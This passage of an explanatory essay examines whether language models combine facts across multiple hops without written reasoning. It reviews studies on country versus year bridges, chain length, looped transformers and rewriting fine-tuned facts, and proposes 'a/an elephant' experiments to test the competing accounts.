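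Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, make a similar case for intervention experiments. An earlier study had found that models write more reasoning on problems that take people longer to solve. When Vankov and colleagues changed how much reasoning gpt-oss-120b wrote, its accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. They suggest that the model may have learned from its training examples to write more about hard problems, even when it doesn't need the extra steps.

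### Controls for a claim of shared mechanism

Researchers who claim that a model and a brain share a mechanism should be able to show that the resemblance survives these checks:

1. Test on whole cities, poems or passages that the analysis has not seen, and choose the layer or brain region before the final test.
2. Run the same analysis on an untrained network and on brain recordings made before learning. The resemblance should disappear.
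3. Add a known signal of realistic strength to real recordings, to make sure that the method can detect it.
4. Compare the result with simple explanations such as word rate, sentence position, closeness in time and fixed word meanings. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) recommends reporting the improvement over such baselines separately from the raw score.
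5. Intervene at natural strengths, and compare the effect with those of random changes and of copying the whole state. The new answer should be the particular one that the theory predicts.
6. Name a different mechanism that would explain the same results, then test a case in which the two predict different answers.
7. Disrupt the same step in both systems, as far as ethics and technology allow, and check that their errors change in the same way.

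## Do these comparisons predict where models will fail?

Someone who remembers that the violin goes with the kettle and the kettle with the hat can usually link the violin to the hat. If language models combine facts in the same way, a model that knows two facts should usually be able to combine them, and a failure should mean that it doesn't know one of them very well. The circuit experiments suggest that a transformer also has to retrieve the linking item, such as the kettle, in an early enough layer and in a form that the second lookup can use, so a model could know both facts perfectly and still fail. We can test both accounts against the mistakes that models make when they have to answer without writing out any steps.

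### Countries and years

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* tests 41 models on 7,232 questions. The most common type asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a particular person was born. To rule out memorised links between the first item and the last (here, the person and the prizewinner), the paper includes a question only if the two never appeared together in about 4.8 billion documents. These documents stand in for the models' training text, which most companies keep private. Each model's score also excludes any question that the model could still get right without the starting item.

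When GPT-4o knew both facts, it combined them without written steps in only 7.6% of cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8.4%. With written steps, GPT-4o succeeded in 92.8%. The low averages come mostly from questions where the bridge, the item linking the two facts, was a year. GPT-4o succeeded in 5.7% of these and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 6.7%. When the bridge was a country, they succeeded in 84.5% and 82.6%. Years were the bridge in 96% of the questions and countries in only 166 questions, so a larger share of country questions would have made both averages much higher.

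The memory analogy doesn't explain this gap. People's success at linking two pairs roughly follows the product of how well they know each pair, and the models could recall both facts whether the bridge was a country or a year. The researchers suggest that facts about countries appear together, or already combined, more often in the training data. In Mistral 7B, a small open model, they could also read the bridge from the model's activity more often when it was a country. This fits the circuit account but doesn't explain why the model forms country bridges more readily than year bridges.

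### From two hops to six

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested longer chains in *ImplicitHop*, linking facts from Wikidata, a public database, across up to six hops. A two-hop question might ask for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. They removed chains in which the database directly linked two items that were not next to each other in the chain, and tested a model's memory on a chain only if it could give each fact separately. Three open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered with their reasoning mode turned off.

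From memory, the models got 37–64% of the two-hop questions right, and no model got more than 12% right at four hops or beyond. They did much better when the prompt contained the facts. These prompts used invented names, so that the models couldn't rely on memory, and included 16 decoy chains with the same relations. All three models were right every time on two hops and at least 94% of the time on three, but their scores also fell on longer chains. Kimi went from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six.

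The shape of that fall is informative. Suppose each link between one fact and the next had the same chance $q$ of succeeding. A chain of $k$ hops has $k-1$ links, so the model's accuracy would be

$$p_k = q^{\,k-1}$$

Kimi's 99% accuracy at three hops gives a $q$ of about 99.5%, which predicts 98% accuracy at six hops. Its actual accuracy there was 29%. Each extra hop was harder than the last. Kimi kept 82% of its accuracy going from three hops to four, 72% from four to five, and 50% from five to six. We would expect this pattern from a model running short of layers, but not from one with a small, fixed risk of forgetting at each step. But the prompts also got longer. Including decoys, a three-hop question came with 51 facts and a six-hop question with 102, so some of the fall may reflect the difficulty of finding the right facts among so many.

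When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, the models got 36–71% of the six-hop questions right, compared with 4–29% from the prompt alone and 2–6% from memory alone. Real names may let a model use one source to fill gaps in the other, or may help it rule out decoys. Detkov and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

The number of hops doesn't predict difficulty well across different tasks. In another test, Detkov and colleagues gave models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points with random two-letter names. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could almost always name a point directly connected to the starting one, but they named a point exactly two hops away only 9–40% of the time. This task also takes two hops, but the model has no relation such as "director of" to identify which connection to follow, and it has to exclude points that are also one hop away.

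### What newer and smaller models can do

Commercial models have since done better with facts from memory. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions on a set designed to make guessing hard. One question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model's score on four-hop questions was close to chance. Its reasoning mode cannot be turned off, so the test relied on a workaround, and there is a small chance that the model sometimes used hidden reasoning.

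Gemini reached those scores with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question as padding. Without the padding, it scored 46% and 18%. This difference is hard to explain with the simplest version of the circuit account, in which models fail because they run out of layers. Padding gives a model more token positions to work at, but no way to carry a bridge found in a late layer back to an early one. Perhaps the extra positions let the model try several lookups in parallel. Someone who thinks of the model as a person would see the padding as giving it time to think.

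The newest result is in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), where "no-CoT" means without a written chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra got all 1,000 questions right on a lookup task with up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. Looking items up differs from recalling facts about the world, so Astra could still do badly on the Wikidata chains from memory. But a rule that models fail after three or four hops would already be wrong for this task. Unwritten reasoning is also improving more generally, so any fixed limit will become outdated. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the length of task models can do this way doubles every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject.

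Astra's result could be reached without ten lookups in a row, because when all the links are in the prompt, a transformer can start joining the middle ones before it has worked through the first. It could link the third item to the fifth while it links the first to the third, then join the two stretches. This is why a few extra layers can add so many steps in the graph-search proof. A model working from memory can't do this, because the prompt doesn't mention the middle items and each lookup has to wait for the one before. This difference could explain much of why models do better when the facts are in the prompt, though Detkov and colleagues did not look inside the models to check.

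Small models may fail even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three people's birth years and, for each of three other people, named which of the first three was born in the same year. The model then had to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. The best models, the 8-billion-parameter transformers, were right about 50% of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

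These were base models, trained only to predict text, with no later training in answering questions. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of such reasoning early in training. A person who could read the six sentences would hardly need examples, so the memory analogy does not predict this failure. The simple form of the circuit account does not predict it either, because an 8-billion-parameter transformer has 32 layers, enough for the two lookups the task needs. But training still has to produce a circuit that performs them.

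### Facts that a model can repeat but not use

The most striking failures involve facts that a model has only just learned, such as those about Russ, Hay and Showing. In tests by Balesni and colleagues, models combined such facts no better than chance, even though their training included 450 other chains with the two-hop answers supplied, and 30 wordings of every question. In the two models where the researchers could measure the probability of an answer, the right answers to the new questions seemed no more likely than answers shuffled at random between questions.

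Balesni and colleagues then tried to train a middle layer of Llama 3 8B to represent the bridge, Hay, at the end of a phrase describing it, such as "Russ's spouse". One version trained the layer's activity to predict "Hay" as an output word, and the other trained it to resemble the model's input vector for "Hay". The model learned to do this for the chains it was trained on but not for others, and its two-hop answers did not improve.

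Llama 3 8B did better with one new fact than with two, having some success when the second fact was an old one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* suggests a possible reason. Researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, using 95% of them in two-hop training questions and presenting the other 5% only individually. After long training, the models could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in the training questions, even when the first had not, but they never learned to answer when the second fact had appeared only on its own.

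The researchers traced this failure to the upper layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer by about layer 5 of 8, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive the bridge and have to look up a second fact. They learn to do this for facts that appear second in the practice questions, but they get no training in doing it for facts the model has seen only on their own. To test this explanation, the researchers gave the upper layers extra training on those facts, using internal states instead of words as input. The model then answered many more of the questions it had been failing.

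The looped version of the model, in which the top four layers reuse the weights of the bottom four, did much better on the same questions.

| Facts the model had practised combining | Ordinary model | Looped model, invented facts | Looped model, facts in ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the second | Improves late in training | 97% | 98% |
| Only the first | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
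| Neither | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

The looped model represented the bridge much as it represented the same item when it appeared as a word, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 means the same direction). In the ordinary model, the similarity was about zero. The circuit account therefore predicted which facts would be hard to combine and a change that would help. But the models were tiny, and the looped version still failed on a third of the hardest questions in ordinary language.

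These results might also help explain why countries make better bridges than years. Ordinary text often goes from a person's country to its capital or president, but seldom from a person's birth year to that year's Nobel laureate, so a model is trained on more examples that use a country as a bridge. This is a guess, but researchers could check it by counting how often each kind of second fact follows an unnamed bridge in an open model's training text.

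### Writing the fact in a form the second hop can use

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, looked for the cause of two-hop failures in the first fact. Shi taught three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters altered facts, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and then asked two-hop questions, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time, and they already knew 86–91% of the second facts, such as who Japan's head of state is. But they answered only 30% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 51–54% for the same kind of question about their original facts.

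To test whether the second lookup still worked, Shi recorded a model's internal state as it processed "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". Copying this state to the end of the phrase describing the person's country raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from under 30% to about 55%, and the other two models also improved. An unrelated country's state did not have this effect. The second lookup was therefore largely intact, but fine-tuning had not supplied it with the new country. Qwen2.5-7B could state the new fact, but in most two-hop questions it still represented the old country at the point where it needed the new one. Its activity in a late layer was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions.

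Shi then changed the training to fix this. Let $d$ be a description such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name, and let $h_t(d)$ be the model's state at layer $t$ at the end of it. Let $e_t(o)$ be the original model's state at the same layer when it takes in the new country's name, $o$. The training adds a penalty for the distance between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d)-e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

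A further penalty keeps the same description unchanged for a few other people, so that the model doesn't start describing them all as Japanese. The training includes no two-hop questions.

| Model | Original facts | New facts, ordinary fine-tuning | New facts, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 38% | 78% |

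The models combined the rewritten facts more often than their original ones. The scoring was generous, since an answer counted if the model got it right in either of two wordings. Under a stricter rule, which also rejected any answer that named the bridge or the old answer, the three smaller models scored 45–53% with rewritten facts and 30–37% with their original ones. Accuracy fell to 22–23% when Shi aimed the training at the vector that makes the model write "Japan". This supports Balesni and colleagues' suspicion that fine-tuning teaches the bridge only as an output.

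On the questions that Balesni and colleagues built from one new fact and one old one, the method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%. The model scored 67% when the question named the bridge, so the method achieved most of the possible improvement. But the method also damaged other knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B had known facts of the same kind as the altered one about other people or things, and afterwards it got about a third of them wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning damaged more than half of them.

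More practice helped much less than changing the form of the fact. An existing method that trains models on specially written reasoning questions scored 27–34%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. After either kind of training, 25–56% of the models' wrong answers were the bridge itself, such as "Japan" when the question asked for the head of state. Gemma made the same sort of mistake when it answered "Florida" for Tampa.

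Shi and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* attribute the failure to different faults, but both could be right. Shi's second facts came from the models' original training, where each country had presumably appeared in many roles. The small transformers failed when the second fact had never followed a bridge. If both facts are new, both faults may occur together, which would explain why Balesni and colleagues found some success with one new fact and none with two. Rewriting the fact about Russ so that the model represents Hay properly would test this. If two-hop accuracy stayed at chance, the new fact about Hay's birthplace would need fixing too.

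### The predictions side by side

In the table, "inferred" means that a prediction follows from an account, but none of the studies here stated it in advance. "Untested" means that no experiment described here has checked the prediction directly.

| Case | Memory analogy | Circuit account | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the model knows each fact | Success follows the product of the two strengths (inferred) | Knowing both is not enough if the bridge comes late or in the wrong form | 37–64% on two hops from memory, with every fact known |
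| New and old facts | New facts combine about as well as the model recalls them (inferred) | New facts fail unless training makes the bridge usable | Chance with two new facts; 17–20% with one, or 49% after rewriting |
| Number of hops | Steady losses at each link (inferred) | A steeper fall as layers run out (inferred) | At most 12% from memory at four hops; a steepening fall in the prompt; ten hops on a lookup task for GPT-6 Astra |
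| Facts in the prompt | Easy at any length, as with notes on a desk (inferred) | Easier than from memory, but still limited by depth | At least 94% up to three hops and 4–29% at six; near chance in small base models |
| A late word that fixes an earlier one | A pause, then few mistakes (inferred, untested) | Mistakes when the later word isn't ready, mostly towards the commoner early word (partly inferred) | Small models write "a" for "an"; untested when the later word needs two hops |

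The circuit account does better, but part of its success is hindsight. Balesni and colleagues proposed the mismatch between output and input only after the order of the layers had failed to explain their results. The repairs are better evidence, because back-patching, and later the looped model and the rewritten facts, might have failed to make any difference.

A more exact experiment would help test the first row. *ImplicitHop* counts a fact as known or unknown, whereas the product rule in people depends on how well they know each fact. Researchers could teach a model many facts with different numbers of repetitions, measure how reliably it recalls each one, and then ask the two-hop questions. The memory analogy would still hold in a weaker form if two-hop accuracy rose with the product of the two recall rates, even if it stayed much lower than in people. Earlier tests suggest there may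 be such a link, since models that knew more single facts also tended to combine them slightly more often, but those tests compared different models rather than stronger and weaker facts within one model.

The memory analogy could account for the second row if the model were compared with a person who has hippocampal damage. People and animals with such damage can learn pairs through practice and still have trouble linking them. Fine-tuning is also gradual, making many small changes to the weights. This comparison describes the failure on new facts rather well, but it is easy to choose after seeing the result, and it gives no reason to expect that a different form of the first fact would repair the inference. To turn it into a prediction, someone would have to specify beforehand which abilities the model shares with such a patient. For example, they might predict that more varied practice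 would help the model more than further repetition. Balesni and colleagues used 30 wordings of each question without success, which is already slight evidence against that prediction.

### An elephant and its article

The last row combines recall and planning. Models seem to choose earlier words to fit a later one mainly over short distances, so the choice between "a" and "an" is a good place to start. Suppose a model has to complete "The animal that symbolises the party of Abraham Lincoln is". The answer is "an elephant", and the bridge is the Republican Party. The answer becomes "a donkey" if Franklin Roosevelt replaces Lincoln. To choose "an", the model must finish both hops before it writes the article, one token before it needs the word "elephant".

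As a control, researchers could name the party in the question. If a model gets the control right but writes "a" much more often when the question mentions only Lincoln, the second hop is finishing too late to guide the article. The circuit account predicts that most mistakes will be "a" in place of "an", because models seem to fall back on "a". Mistakes should also be rarer with bridges that models handle well, such as countries, than with years. A person would probably have "elephant" ready before saying "an", since the two words form a single unit in speech, and could pause if it wasn't ready. Difficulty should therefore show up in people mainly as a delay.

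The word a model writes after a wrong "a" would help to locate the failure. "A elephant" would mean the answer was available one token later. "A donkey" is harder to interpret, because the recall may have failed or the article may have steered the model towards a noun that fits it. Researchers could separate these cases by putting "a" into the prompt on questions where the model had chosen "an" on its own. In the question about lost keys, putting a wrong verb in the prompt did not change Gemma's number, so "a elephant" seems the more likely result.

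The same question could test preparation over a longer distance. Researchers could ask for a sentence that begins with "Large" or "Small", depending on the animal's size, and ends with the animal's name. The model would then need the result of both hops at its first word. If it began with "Small" and still ended with "elephant", it would have recalled the answer too late to prepare for it. If it began with "Large" but ended with "donkey", the two words would have come from different candidates, and researchers could use the bridge swap to find out which word depended on the Republican Party.
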